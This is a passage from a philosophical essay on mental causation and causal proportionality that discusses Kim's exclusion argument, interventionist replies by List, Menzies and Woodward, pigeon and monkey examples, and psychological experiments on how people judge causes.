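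One response is to give the two causes different effects. Many different arm movements can make up the action of reaching for the fruit, so perhaps the intention causes the action and the firing pattern causes the particular movement. Kim's defenders can reply to this with the principle that whatever causes a higher-level property also causes the state that realizes it on that occasion. The intention would then cause the movement as well and again compete with the firing pattern. The philosopher Lei Zhong rejects this principle, and McDonnell illustrates his reasoning with a machine that presents a red card whenever someone presses a button but leaves the shade to chance. Pressing the button causes the card to be red, but on Zhong's test it does not cause the card to be scarlet, because it could just as well have produced a crimson one.

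The argument may also prove too much. Molecules realize the firing pattern, and particles realize the molecules. As Bermúdez and Cahen (2015) explain in *Mental Causation and Exclusion*, if a realizer always displaces what it realizes, then nothing above the most basic physical level causes anything, and if there is no most basic level, nothing causes anything. Ned Block called this problem *causal drainage*. It is a good reason to suspect that one of the argument's premises is false, but it does not show which one.

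### What the monkey recordings show

Woodward, and then List and Menzies, illustrate the dispute with the Andersen group's program, published in *Science* in 2004. It used neural recordings to predict which of eight targets a monkey would reach for, and was right 67.5% of the time. According to List and Menzies, the group ultimately aimed to develop prosthetic devices that paralysed people could control through their intentions to reach for things.

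The result shows that firing in this region carries a good deal of information about where the monkey is about to reach. But prediction alone doesn't establish causation, since a barometer predicts storms well without causing them. The program decodes an intention without setting one, so its success concerns the probability of a reach given an observed firing pattern, or P(reach | pattern) in Pearl's notation. The argument about causes needs the probability of a reach when something sets that pattern, or P(reach | do(pattern)).

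The study also did not measure the monkeys' intentions independently of their reaches. List and Menzies describe the monkeys as revealing their intentions in their movements, so the correlation is strictly between firing and movement. Weslake, in *Difference-making, Closure, and Exclusion*, calls the philosophers' version of the case an idealization. That version assumes that the monkey reaches when and only when its neurons fire in a certain aggregate pattern, whereas the program was wrong about one time in three. Some of these errors may come from the program or the small sample of neurons, and some from a looser connection between firing and reaching. The accuracy figure does not show how many errors come from each source.

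Weslake adds that once the aggregate firing rates are known, the firing of individual neurons is not correlated with the intentions. This supports the claim that one intention can have many realizers. But it does not show that the monkey would still have reached if an experimenter had replaced one realizer with another, as the philosophical argument assumes. The example is therefore best read as a clear model of how a mental and a neural cause might be related, and its assumptions still need testing in monkeys.

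### Why the exact firing pattern may not be the cause

List and Menzies reply to Kim with their two conditions for making a difference. The exact firing pattern that realizes the monkey's intention to reach for the fruit on this occasion meets the presence condition, because it suffices for the reach. But if that pattern had been absent, a slightly different one would probably have realized the same intention, and the monkey would have reached anyway. The pattern therefore fails the absence condition, while the intention meets both. On this account, Kim was wrong to infer from the sufficiency of the firing pattern that the intention causes nothing.

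Replacing sufficiency with difference-making might repair Kim's principle. Under the revised principle, a property and its realizer never both make a difference to the same effect. The realizer may make the difference and exclude the higher-level property, as Kim expected (*upwards exclusion*), or the higher-level property may make the difference and exclude its realizer (*downwards exclusion*).

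List and Menzies prove that the revised principle is true of some systems and false of others. According to their *compatibility result*, *M* and *N* both make a difference to *B* if and only if three things hold:

- *B* occurs in all the closest situations in which *M* is present.
- *B* does not occur in any of the closest situations in which *M* is absent.
- *B* does not occur in any of the closest situations without *N* in which *M* is still present.

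Here "closest" has the meaning that weak centring gives it, so the closest situations may include some besides the actual one. The proof is short:

1. *N* is actually present, and so is *M*. The closest situations with *N* are therefore among the closest situations with *M*. If the reach occurs in all the closest situations with *M*, it also occurs in all the closest situations with *N*, so *N* meets the presence condition whenever *M* does.
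2. *N* guarantees *M*, so every situation without *M* is also a situation without *N*. In some of the closest situations without *N*, the intention may be missing too, and there the monkey does not reach, because *M* meets the absence condition. In the others, a different pattern realizes the intention.
3. *N* therefore meets the absence condition exactly when the monkey also fails to reach in the situations where a different pattern realizes the intention.

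The table applies the result to pigeons that have just pecked at a crimson card. Crimson is the realizer and red is the higher-level property.

| What the pigeon pecks at | Which other cards might have appeared | Does red make a difference? | Does crimson make a difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| any red | scarlet or blue, just as easily | yes | no, because a scarlet card would also have brought a peck |
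| only crimson | scarlet or blue, just as easily | no, because a scarlet card is red and would not have brought a peck | yes |
| only crimson | scarlet, but only if the trainer had lost the crimson card she always uses | yes | yes |
| any red | only blue | yes | yes |

The pigeon in the top row is an instance of downwards exclusion, and the crimson-only pigeon below it is an instance of upwards exclusion. A monkey would be another instance of upwards exclusion if it performed some very specific action only when its neurons fired in pattern *N*, and not when another pattern realized the same intention. Upwards exclusion can also occur because the higher-level property fails the absence condition. Suppose a pigeon pecks only at crimson cards and at worms, and its trainer attaches worms to all her blue cards. If the card had not been crimson, she would have used a scarlet one, and the pigeon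 would not have pecked. If the card had not been red, she would have used a blue one, and the pigeon would have pecked at the worm.

List and Menzies call a causal relation *realization-insensitive* if the effect still occurs under some small changes in how the cause is realized, and *realization-sensitive* if the effect disappears in all the closest situations where the cause has a different realizer. A higher-level property that makes a difference to an effect excludes its realizer as a difference-maker if and only if the relation is realization-insensitive. One property can have relations of both kinds. In Weslake's example, someone's intention to dial a phone number makes a difference both to whether they dial and to whether their hand shakes. If a slightly different neural pattern had realized the intention, the person would still have dialled but their hand would not have shaken. The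 intention therefore excludes the neural pattern as a difference-maker for the dialling but not for the shaking.

The bottom row of the table, which uses Jäger's box with one crimson disk and one blue one, shows a weakness in the definition. The pigeon responds to every shade of red exactly as the pigeon in the top row does. But no other shade of red is among the closest alternatives, so the relation trivially counts as realization-sensitive. The definition therefore depends both on how an animal responds to different realizers and on how easily those realizers could have occurred. An experimenter studying the animal wants to know how it responds, and can find out by testing the missing shades.

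List and Menzies argue that higher-level causal relations are usually realization-insensitive because people expect a causal relation to hold despite modest changes in circumstances. They cite Lewis's story of a strong letter of recommendation that wins someone a job. The rival candidate moves to a distant city, marries there and has descendants. Without the letter, one of these descendants would never have lived, and so would never have died. But people hesitate to say that the letter caused the death, because many small changes would have broken the causal chain. List and Menzies treat a change of realizer as another modest change despite which a higher-level relation should hold. This plausibly describes what scientists look for, but whether a particular intention meets the standard depends on the brain in question.

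### Causation as production

Kim would not have accepted that the pigeon and monkey examples refute him. He said the causation at issue was generation, or effective production, which he considered in many ways stronger than one event's depending on another. On this view, a firing pattern might produce a reach even if, without it, another pattern would have produced the same reach.

List and Menzies object that nobody has explained what production is. Kim referred to Elizabeth Anscombe, who treated it as a basic notion. Woodward suggested that one event produces another if the second would follow the first under a wide range of background conditions. But on that reading, a man's taking contraceptive pills produces his failure to become pregnant, even though he would not have become pregnant without them. List and Menzies add that controlled experiments look for difference-makers, and that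 people need difference-makers to control an outcome.

The pill example defeats one reading of production, but a defender of Kim could say instead that production is a physical process that runs from cause to effect, such as the passage of signals from the brain to the muscles. Such theories have trouble with causes that are absences. When a plant dies because nobody watered it, no process runs from the missing water to the plant. And if production is only such a process, nobody in the debate needs to deny that the firing pattern produces the reach. That claim leaves open whether the monkey would have reached without the intention, which is what an interventionist wants to know.

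Weslake replies to Kim without relying on a theory of causation. There is good evidence that every event that has a cause has a sufficient physical condition, and that some events have causes that supervene on those conditions. If both are true, a sufficient physical condition does not rule out a higher-level cause. Kim could answer that his argument casts doubt on the evidence for higher-level causes, but then his Exclusion premise would have to be more certain than, say, the finding that air pressure affects wind speed, and it is hard to see why it would be.

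### Whether the physical world still has enough causes

List and Menzies save the intention at the expense of the firing pattern. Bermúdez and Cahen argue that the price is too high, because if the intention excludes the pattern, the arm's movement is a physical event without a physical cause. That contradicts Closure, which most physicalists regard as central to their position. They consider three responses on Menzies's behalf:

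- *Accept the violation.* Menzies did so in a later paper, where he allowed that some physical effects have no physical difference-makers. Kim had warned that if Closure fails, physics has to refer to non-physical causes, perhaps even souls, to give a complete account of the world.
- *Weaken Closure* so that it requires only a sufficient physical condition for every physical effect. Bermúdez and Cahen then ask what explains the movement. If the intention does, physics cannot explain every physical event. If the firing pattern does, the explanation cites something without which the movement would have happened anyway.
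- *Make every mental cause realization-sensitive*, so that the intention and the pattern both make a difference. A slightly different pattern would then have left the monkey motionless, which conflicts with the idea that one intention can have many realizers, even in the same animal.

The objection to weakening Closure is the least convincing of these. It assumes that a cause explains an effect only if the effect would have been absent in the closest situations without the cause. A physicist who explains the arm's movement by the firing pattern can instead point to other patterns, not necessarily the closest alternatives, that would have left the arm still. Many interventionists require no more than this of a cause, and Weslake defends this weaker requirement.

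Weslake contrasts two definitions of "making a difference". The strict one requires that *every* relevant alternative to the cause change the effect, while the weak one, as in Woodward's minimal condition M*, requires only that *some* relevant alternative change it. He supports the weak definition with the example of a plant that lives if it gets a moderate amount of water but dies if it gets none or too much. Suppose nobody waters it, and it dies. On the strict definition, the lack of water made no difference, since too much water would also have killed the plant. The difference-maker would have to be the odd condition of getting either no water or too much. On the weak definition, the lack of water is a cause because a moderate amount would have saved the plant.

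He also argues that the weak way follows from a natural account of sufficiency. In a deterministic model, a value of *X* is sufficient for a value of *Y* if *Y* takes that value whatever the other variables do. If *Y* could have had a different value, *X* would have had to differ too, so *Y* changes under some alternative value of *X*. Sufficient states are therefore causes, and Closure survives even when it requires a physical cause rather than just a sufficient physical condition.

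On this view, crimson caused Sophie's peck, and the firing pattern caused the reach. Weslake explains people's reluctance to say so by what such statements suggest in conversation. Naming crimson as the cause, for example, implies that other colours would not have worked. He also observes that our judgement about the pigeon stays the same whether we imagine that a non-crimson card would have been scarlet or blue, whereas List and Menzies's account makes the judgement depend on which colour it would have been.

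The intention and the firing pattern are then both causes of the same reach. Cai reads Woodward as rejecting Kim's premise that there is no overdetermination. Two gunmen who shoot the same victim are independent causes, because either shot alone would have killed him. The firing pattern, however, cannot occur without the intention it realizes. If "overdetermination" applies only to independent causes, Kim's Exclusion premise fails instead. The difference between these two descriptions seems to be only verbal.

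Jäger keeps Exclusion but, unlike Kim, gives up the claim that every physical property with a cause has a microphysical cause, because some physical effects have only higher-level proportional causes. In his account, a proportional cause must be both required and enough for its effect, and a cause is enough only if no narrower event is required. Suppose that an intention and the firing pattern that realizes it were both proportional causes of a reach. The pattern would then be required, and because it is narrower than the intention, the intention would not be enough. So two causes cannot both be proportional to the same effect if one guarantees the other.

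Bermúdez and Cahen's complaint about Closure therefore also applies to Jäger, at least if "cause" means proportional cause. He allows readers who dislike that usage to replace "cause" with "proportional causation" throughout. His result would then be that only one level can have the right amount of detail for a given effect. That result about levels of description is useful and compatible with Closure, but it no longer answers Kim's question about which states are causes at all.

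McDonnell objects that if causes had to be proportional to their effects, many ordinary causal claims would be false. A dog's bark would not count as waking the baby, because any loud noise would have done so, and the hemlock would likewise not count as killing Socrates. The strict view also mishandles *pre-emption*, in which a backup cause would have produced the effect if the actual cause had not. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a window, but Billy would have broken it if she hadn't. Her throw fails the absence condition because the window would have broken without it, while "a child's throw" meets both conditions. The strict view then implies that Suzy's throw did not break the window. List and Menzies set aside cases with backup causes, but a theory that gets Suzy's throw wrong hardly rests on an independently plausible account of causation.

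McDonnell concludes that proportionality concerns the quality of explanations and therefore cannot answer Kim, whose premises concern causation. That seems right, but an interventionist doesn't need proportionality to reply to Kim. Under M*, the intention is a cause if some intervention that changes it would change the reach, whether or not the intention is proportional to the effect. The reply then depends on whether anyone can intervene on an intention.

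### Intervening on a property that supervenes

The conditions on interventions seem to rule out any intervention on the intention. Such an intervention must not affect the reach by any route that bypasses the intention, and it must leave the other causes of the reach unchanged. But nobody can change the intention without changing the firing pattern that realizes it, and that pattern is also a cause of the reach. Every change to the intention therefore violates the conditions. If no intervention on the intention is possible, then by M* the intention causes nothing, which is Kim's conclusion and the one interventionism was supposed to avoid. The philosopher Michael Baumgartner raised this problem in a series of papers from 2009 onwards.

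Shapiro and Sober (2007) discuss a similar line of thought, which they call the master argument for epiphenomenalism. Butterfield (2012) quotes their statement of it in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*. According to the argument, a mental property seems to have no causal powers beyond those of the physical state on which it supervenes, and so seems to have none of its own. Shapiro and Sober reply that the argument relies on the wrong test. To find out whether a mental property affects something, an experimenter should change the property while holding fixed any common cause of the property and the effect, but should not also try to hold fixed the physical state that realizes the property. That state guarantees the property, so the test would require the property to be absent while something sufficient for it was present. Similarly, nobody could test whether a purse with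 less money would still buy a ticket by reducing the amount while keeping exactly the same notes and coins.

Butterfield thinks the master argument fails completely on an interventionist account. Shapiro and Sober show that the test it seems to require is incoherent, so that test cannot rule out the intention as a cause. An epiphenomenalist may still reply that the intention has not passed a test either, and that every test left to the experimenter also changes the firing pattern.

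Woodward responded in 2015 by revising the definition of an intervention. According to McDonnell, he regards the original definition as meant for models whose variables are suitably independent of one another, and treats the revision as a clarification. For models that include a property and its realizer, he proposed a second definition, IV*. Under IV*, an intervention on the higher-level property may also change the realizer, because that change is part of what it is to change the property. The intervention still must not affect the outcome by other routes. If the trainer swaps a red card for a blue one, the change of shade is allowed, but a noise that frightens Sophie still spoils the test.

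Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, reject this revision. They follow Baumgartner and his co-author Lorenzo Casini in objecting that Woodward relaxes the condition only to let supervening causes in. They think that interventionism, used in this way, may mistake non-causal relations for causal ones. Their formal argument starts from a system whose lower-level state at one moment is *x*ₜ and whose higher-level state *X*ₜ is a function *b* of it. Suppose the higher-level state appears to help determine what happens next. In simplified form:

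*x*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, *X*ₜ), where *X*ₜ = *b*(*x*ₜ)

Substituting *b*(*x*ₜ) for *X*ₜ gives *x*ₜ₊₁ = *p*(*x*ₜ, *b*(*x*ₜ)), which depends on *x*ₜ alone. Because the higher-level state no longer appears in the equation, Ohmura and colleagues conclude that it is an epiphenomenon.

Ohmura and colleagues then describe a model in which neural networks compute functions such as *X* and *Y*. The higher-level cause is a sequence of numbers that specifies an equation these functions should satisfy, for example *XY* = *YX*. The system measures how far the equation is from holding and adjusts the networks to reduce the error. The sequence changes according to its own law and does not supervene on the networks, so an experimenter could change it and leave the networks as they are. The change would affect the networks only through the later adjustments. Ohmura and colleagues allow that interventions on the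 sequence may support causal inference, so they reject interventionism only for properties that supervene.

The substitution argument shows that someone who knows the whole lower-level state can predict the next state without mentioning the higher level. It does not show that the higher level makes no difference, since the same substitution would remove temperature or pH from any equation that also contained the full molecular state. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that such quantities influence mechanisms in living things but set them aside as irrelevant to agency. The proposed cause also seems to avoid Kim's problem rather than solve it. If the system is physical, something physical has to store the sequence. The sequence supervenes on whatever stores it, so we can still ask whether the sequence or that physical state is the cause.

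### Whether evidence could favour the revised definition

No experiment can decide directly between Baumgartner's strict reading of the conditions and Woodward's revision, because it would have to change an intention while keeping its realizer the same, and both sides agree that nobody can do this. They also agree about the results of every experiment that can be done. The revision is preferable because the strict reading has unacceptable consequences elsewhere. If a model includes both RED and SCARLET, the strict reading implies that the trainer can never intervene on RED by replacing a scarlet card, although swapping cards is the obvious way to find out whether redness matters to Sophie. The same holds for the amount of money in a purse. An epiphenomenalist could accept all these consequences, but would then have no objection specific to mental causes.

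Evidence can still show whether a particular higher-level property has no causal effect. Suppose a turnstile opens for anything made of metal. A visitor who offers ten euros in coins gets through, and one who offers a five-euro note does not. Both the amount and the outcome differ, so the amount would count as a cause if the revised definition allowed every change in the realizer. But when an experimenter varies the amount using only metal money, the turnstile opens every time, so the amount makes no difference. The realizer as a whole has to change when the amount does, but some of its features, such as being metal, need not, and a careful experimenter holds those fixed.

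The opposite test keeps the higher-level property fixed and varies its realizers. If different collections of notes and coins worth ten euros all buy the ticket, and collections worth less do not, it makes sense to say that the amount matters. When the realizers do not matter, Woodward calls the result conditional irrelevance. If different realizers have different effects, setting the higher-level property has no determinate effect, as with the doctor who tried to set total cholesterol.

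To test this in the monkey, researchers would produce firing patterns that differ in the timing of individual spikes but have the same average rate, and then change the average. If the monkey's reaches changed with the average but not with the timing, the exact pattern would be too detailed a description of the cause. But the average firing rate is also a property of neurons, so the experiment would support a coarser neural description. To call that description an intention, the researchers would need a way to identify what the monkey intends without relying on its neurons or on the reach they are trying to explain.

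## What the verdict shows once the mechanism is fully known

Suppose the trainer has found that Sophie pecks at every shade of red and at nothing else, so "red" describes the cause of the peck better than "scarlet" does. Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with "scarlet". *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* distinguishes three views. On the metaphysical view, the claim that the scarlet colour caused the peck is false. On the epistemic view, it is true but explains less than the claim that red did. On the pragmatic view, it is true, and its only fault is that it is the wrong thing to say in most conversations.

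These views are hard to tell apart while the trainer knows little about Sophie, because she then learns something from "red" that she would not learn from "scarlet". They are easier to tell apart if the trainer has a list of every shade in the spectrum, each marked "peck" or "no peck", and knows that today's card was scarlet. It is not obvious that someone who says "because it was red" knows anything about the peck that this trainer does not.

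### Whether the scarlet claim is false

List and Menzies count only the redness as making a difference, so on their account it alone caused the peck. On the stronger of Woodward's two readings, Yablo held the same view. McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, defends this strict view against the complaint that it makes ordinary causal claims false. For example, Socrates would still have died if he had eaten a dozen hemlock leaves instead of drinking the poison, so drinking hemlock does not seem proportional to his death, yet almost everyone would say that it killed him.

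McDonald replies that a causal claim comes with an unspoken range of alternatives. A variable's values should cover that range and be mutually exclusive. If drinking was the only way for Socrates to take the poison, and hemlock was the only poison available, then "drinks hemlock/does not drink hemlock" covers the range and is proportional to his death. By the same reasoning, the claim that the chip's being scarlet caused the pigeon to peck is true near a factory that makes paint chips only in scarlet and cyan, but false where a chip could have any colour.

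McDonald reports that McDonnell and Weslake deny that such judgements depend on context, on the grounds that people agree about Socrates without hearing what the alternatives were. McDonald's answer relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's argument that listeners expect a speaker to say as much as is relevant and no more. If the story does not mention hemlock leaves, listeners assume that leaves were not an option, so they all fill in the same range of alternatives. That is a reasonable explanation of the agreement.

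The complete map raises a problem for this view, however. It gives Sophie's response to each shade, and none of its entries changes when the trainer moves to the factory town, but McDonald's verdict on the scarlet claim changes from false to true. Someone who knows everything about how Sophie responds to colour therefore still cannot say whether scarlet caused the peck without knowing which alternatives the speaker has in mind. The two sides also agree on every entry, so no further experiment on Sophie could settle their dispute. The strict view is a possible rule for using the word "cause", but it does not add to what the trainer knows about the bird.

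### Whether it is true but explains less

Woodward thinks the scarlet claim is true but leaves out how Sophie responds to crimson. He does not make proportionality a condition of truth, partly because proportionality, unlike truth, comes in degrees.

The complete map leaves nothing out, so P* ranks it equally with "red" and allows the coarse variable without requiring it. Woodward accepts this, and his strongest objection to the map would be that it is less economical.

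Hitchcock, in *Proportionality and Causal Dependence*, explains why the map does so well. A 32-pound picture falls off a hook that can hold up to 20 pounds. Yablo's principle favours "it weighed more than 20 pounds" over "it weighed 32 pounds". But an explanation can also state both that the picture weighed 32 pounds and that pictures fall if and only if they weigh more than 20 pounds. The exact weight records what happened, and the rule shows how falling depends on weight. Hitchcock thinks discussions of proportionality have tacitly assumed that a single description of the cause must do both.

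He also gives a reason to prefer the exact weight, since it helps answer other questions, such as what shipping will cost, whether he can lift the picture, and whether a 40-pound hook would hold it. "More than 20 pounds" is useful only for the one hook. In his reply, Woodward grants that a model with several effects may need a finer variable than any one of them requires. But he adds that in some sciences one level of description works for a family of effects, as the level of temperature, pressure and volume does for gases, and he suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables instead of single pairs of cause and effect. This amendment seems sensible, since a trainer who also has to reorder ink needs to know the shade as well as whether it is red.

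When the complete map from shades to effects is known, the account based on determinate effects still selects red/not red, but only for reasons of economy. The account seems to give a firmer preference because the red claim is more informative than the scarlet/cyan claim, but that argument compares short claims that one variable causes another. Someone with the complete map can see that all the reds have the same effect, and someone with the red claim and a list of the red shades can write out the map, so neither is more informative.

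### Whether it is only less apt

T. D. Bontly and C. Maslen hold the pragmatic view, on which the only fault in naming scarlet as the cause is that it suggests crimson would not have worked. A speaker can generally withdraw what a remark merely suggests without contradiction, but not what it states. "Her seeing a scarlet card made her peck, though any red would have done" sounds consistent. This is some evidence that the fault lies in what "scarlet" suggests, although a defender of the strict view could reply that the sentence sounds consistent only because people speak loosely about causes.

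A listener who has the complete map cannot be misled in this way, so the pragmatic view gives her no reason to prefer "red". If she still finds "red" the better explanation, the pragmatic view is incomplete. The table compares the answers.

| What proportionality does | "The card's being scarlet caused the peck" | The complete map, with the fact that the card was scarlet |
|---|---|---|
| It decides what is a cause (List and Menzies; McDonald) | false, unless no other red was a relevant alternative | accurate, but the shade is still not the cause |
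| It favours the fuller account of the dependence (Woodward) | true, but omits the other reds | as good as "red" |
| It selects the coarsest variable with determinate effects | true of scarlet rather than cyan, but less informative than the red claim | as informative as "red", with more detail than necessary |
| It guides what to say (Bontly; Maslen) | true, but liable to mislead | no reason to prefer either |

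### Conditional irrelevance

If the map is as good as "red", it remains to explain why anyone may ignore the map. Woodward answers with the notion of conditional irrelevance. Let *X* be a higher-level variable or set of variables, *Y* a more detailed set, and *E* the effect. *Y* is irrelevant to *E* conditional on *X* if three things hold:

- Some interventions on *X* change *E*.
- Some interventions on *Y* change *E*.
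- Once an intervention has fixed *X*, no further change in *Y* that is compatible with that value of *X* changes *E*.

The standard example is a gas in a sealed container. Describing each molecule takes six numbers, three for its position and three for its momentum, so a full description of the gas is very long. The molecules do affect the pressure, since speeding them all up raises it. But if an experimenter holds the temperature and volume fixed, rearranging the molecules doesn't change the pressure. Those two numbers therefore include all the information in the full description that is relevant to the pressure. Woodward notes that this holds for all microscopic states except a set of measure zero.

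Conditional irrelevance requires more than multiple realization. Total cholesterol has several realizers, but if they affect the heart differently, their proportions still matter once the total is fixed. Conditional irrelevance can also hold for one effect and fail for another. For example, fixing a gas's temperature and volume does not make quantum mechanics irrelevant to its specific heat, the heat needed to warm a given amount of it by one degree.

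Woodward thinks exact irrelevance is uncommon and allows weaker versions, in which the details matter only for rare states or outside the conditions people usually meet. He does not expect psychology to pass even a weak version easily. Facts about the brain probably matter to much of what people do even when their psychological states are fixed, and he thinks an explanation that cites both is then better than a purely psychological one. So in the case of the monkey's reach, nobody should assume in advance that the intention screens off all the neural detail.

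### Robertson's generalisation

Robertson (2021), in *Autonomy generalised; or, Why doesn’t physics matter more?*, extends the idea beyond causes. She asks why ecologists can study the migration of wildebeest without learning quantum mechanics, although the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of that theory, presumably applies to wildebeest. Her answer uses probabilities. Let *A* be a higher-level fact, *B* another higher-level fact on which *A* depends, and *b* a lower-level fact that realizes *B*. Then *A* is autonomous from *b* given *B* if:

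P(*A* | *b*) > P(*A*), but P(*A* | *B* and *b*) = P(*A* | *B*)

In her example, *A* is that the water in a kettle boils, *B* is that its temperature is 100°C, and *b* is the exact motion of its molecules. Learning how the molecules move raises the probability that the water boils, but not for someone who already knows the temperature. The imperfectly trained Sophie also meets the condition if her four shades are equally common. The probability of a peck is then 0.5 overall and 0.9 given scarlet, given red, or given both.

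The dependence of *A* on *B* need not be causal. It can be a law, or an equation for how a system changes over time. This makes the account more general than Woodward's, but meeting the condition therefore does not show that *B* causes *A*. For example, the condition is met when *A* is a storm, *B* is a low barometer reading, and *b* is the exact position of the needle, although the reading does not cause the storm. To draw a causal conclusion, the investigator has to use probabilities under interventions, as Woodward does.

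Robertson also lets the equality hold only approximately. She imagines that Sophie pecks at red targets but does nothing when the light reaching her eye has a wavelength of exactly 653 nanometres. Adding a background condition that excludes this wavelength removes the exception. Robertson contrasts this with total cholesterol, where she thinks no background condition would reduce the difference that HDL and LDL make. That seems too strong. Among people whose HDL is low, total cholesterol can change only if LDL changes, so raising the total from low to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease. The two cases differ in how much the condition excludes. Sophie's excludes one wavelength and leaves "red" useful almost everywhere, while the cholesterol condition excludes everyone with high HDL and makes total cholesterol just a proxy for LDL.

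The strongest part of Robertson's case is historical. Sadi Carnot worked out his theory of heat engines while believing that heat was a fluid, and physicists had to change surprisingly little of it when they learned that heat is molecular motion. The ideal gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature, follows from both classical and quantum assumptions about molecules. These scientists succeeded without knowing the details, and Robertson infers that the details were irrelevant to what they studied. This inference is good because if scientists ignored lower-level details only to save effort, their neglect should have led to more errors. Some biological questions do depend on lower-level details, though. Evolutionary biology can explain why European robins migrate, but explaining how they navigate requires quantum mechanics.

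### Whether higher-level explanations are better for a reasoner without limits

Weslake and Franklin-Hall ask whether, if physics were complete and calculation were no obstacle, there would still be a reason to explain a market crash by interest rates rather than by particles. Weslake says there would, and calls the opposite view Fundamentalism. Franklin-Hall reports that many people consider higher-level explanations superior, but she does not argue for this view herself. Both think interventionism gives the wrong answer. It rates an explanation by how many questions it answers about what would have happened if things had been different, and a complete physics would answer all of them. Franklin-Hall concludes that by this standard high-level explanations are "uniformly impoverished".

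Woodward's first reply is that an explanation has to be exhibited, not just derivable in principle. His example is the physicist Richard Feynman, who had helped create quantum electrodynamics, the theory that governs electrons. In the mid-1950s, Feynman remarked that he did not understand why some materials are superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance. He knew the equations from which an explanation presumably followed, but he lacked an account of the features on which superconductivity depends. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer later supplied one. Similarly, someone who claims that share prices follow from particle physics has not shown what would have changed them.

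This describes well what scientists look for, but it does not meet the challenge as Weslake and Franklin-Hall pose it. A reasoner without limits could write out the physical derivation on request. Woodward himself says that a derivation can count as exhibited even if humans cannot follow it. By his standard, then, such a reasoner would be exhibiting an explanation in terms of particles, and the requirement would give it no reason to prefer "red" or "interest rates".

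Part of the Feynman example still holds. Deriving that one piece of metal conducts without resistance does not by itself show which features of the metal could have been different without changing the result. To find that out, even a reasoner without limits has to derive what would happen in many other cases and compare them. It then has something like the trainer's complete map, from which it can see which differences matter, but it does not have to state what it finds in coarse terms.

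Conditional irrelevance also still holds once the mechanism is fully known, because it concerns what would happen under interventions, not what anyone can calculate. Woodward points out that even if a gas's behaviour is implicit in the physics, the microscopic details might matter in ways that no short description could capture, or a few variables such as temperature might capture everything relevant. An unlimited reasoner would find out which was true. Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who remark that if the microscopic details usually mattered in this way, modelling a bulldozer would mean modelling its quarks. People need coarse descriptions because of their own limits, but only facts about the world can explain why such a description works.

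Woodward therefore claims only that a higher-level explanation can be *no worse* than a physical one. Weslake proposes that it is better when it would also hold in physically impossible worlds. The ideal gas law, for instance, would be true in a world governed by Newton's mechanics, and so covers more possibilities than a quantum-mechanical explanation. Woodward answers that the law would also hold in a world where little men pushed the molecules around in the right way, and that this possibility does not help it explain real gases. The law explains them because our world's physics has certain general features that lead to it. Other possible theories share those features, which helps show that the remaining details do not matter, but the features explain real gases only because our world has them.

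Woodward's answer to Weslake seems right, and the evidence supports the more modest claim. Woodward also doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about explanations nobody will ever see. Someone who insists that "red" would be better for every possible reasoner has to add a standard, such as economy, and explain why a reasoner with unlimited time and memory should care about it.

### What people count as a cause

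Several experiments have tested whether people's causal judgements follow proportionality and stability. Lien and Cheng (2000), in *Distinguishing Genuine from Spurious Causes*, gave participants information about the colours and shapes of various substances and whether plants bloomed after receiving them. Participants could classify the colours narrowly or broadly, for example as warm or cool. They tended to settle on the level at which the cause made the greatest difference to the probability of blooming. Applied to the four-shade Sophie, this rule selects "red", because a red card raises the probability of a peck by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 over the alternatives, and a scarlet one by only 0.9 − 0.37 = 0.53.

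A preference of this kind does not show that people think the narrower claim is false. *Experiments on Causal Exclusion* (Blanchard, Murray and Lombrozo 2022) reports three experiments on whether laypeople share Kim's intuition that a property and its realizer compete to be the cause. Participants were willing to call both of them causes and saw nothing wrong with an effect having two causes related in this way. This counts against the strict view as a description of how people use the word "cause", though a philosopher could still recommend it as an improvement on ordinary usage.

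In *Stable Causal Relationships Are Better Causal Relationships* (2018), Vasilyeva, Blanchard and Lombrozo kept the overall strength of a causal relation constant and varied whether it held across background circumstances. Participants were more willing to endorse causal and explanatory claims when the relation was stable, and a further experiment suggested they saw stable relations as better guides to action.

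In *Building Compressed Causal Models of the World*, Kinney and Lombrozo (2024) combined both preferences by proposing that people want a causal model to be as compressed as possible, unless compressing it loses information they need for a decision. Six studies with more than 2,000 participants in total supported the proposal. The trainer faced the same trade-off in deciding whether to merge scarlet and crimson when Sophie pecked at crimson less often.

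These results support the idea that proportionality is useful, and they are relevant to whether the strict view fits ordinary language. They cannot show whether "red" explains better than a complete map. Hitchcock doubts that the existing literature, including Lien and Cheng's work, shows whether people store the exact value of a cause separately from a rule about its effects or try to fit both into one description. He expects this to be hard to test, because a question that uses the word "cause" may not bring out the difference and everyday English has no easy way to express it. No survey could settle what would be best for a reasoner without human limits, because all the participants have those limits.

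### Deriving the preference from communication

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, start from what a speaker does when she answers someone's "why" question. They argue that the familiar virtues of explanations, including the right level of abstraction, emerge from this exchange, so a theory does not have to list them separately. Their model has three stages:

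1. A *literal listener* takes "*E* because *C*" to mean that *C* was an actual cause of *E*. He rules out every possibility in which it was not, and then chooses the action that now looks best.
2. A *speaker*, who knows the truth, chooses the answer that will lead this listener to the best result, minus the cost of producing and understanding it.
3. A *pragmatic listener* works out what must be true if such a speaker chose that answer, and acts on it.

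Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how well the pragmatic listener does after hearing it minus how well he would have done without it. In one of their examples, a thatched house burns down during a drought, and a neighbour with a thatched roof asks why. "Because of the thatch" and "because of the drought" may both be true and rule out equally many possibilities, but the first is the better explanation for him because he is deciding whether to replace his roof. When the speaker does not know what the listener will have to decide, Harding and colleagues suppose that the listener plays a *manipulation game*, in which he scores by picking a variable that would change the outcome.

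To apply the model to Sophie, suppose Bob has seen her peck at a scarlet card. He thinks it equally likely that she pecks at every shade of red and that she pecks only at scarlet. He can bet that she will peck at a crimson card tomorrow, winning 1 if she does and losing 1 if she doesn't, or decline and get nothing. He takes "because *C*" to mean that the peck would not have happened without *C*, and he assumes that if the card had not been scarlet, it would have been crimson.

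- "Because it was red" is true on both possibilities, so the literal listener remains undecided and takes the bet half the time. "Because it was scarlet" is true only if she pecks at nothing but scarlet, so he declines.
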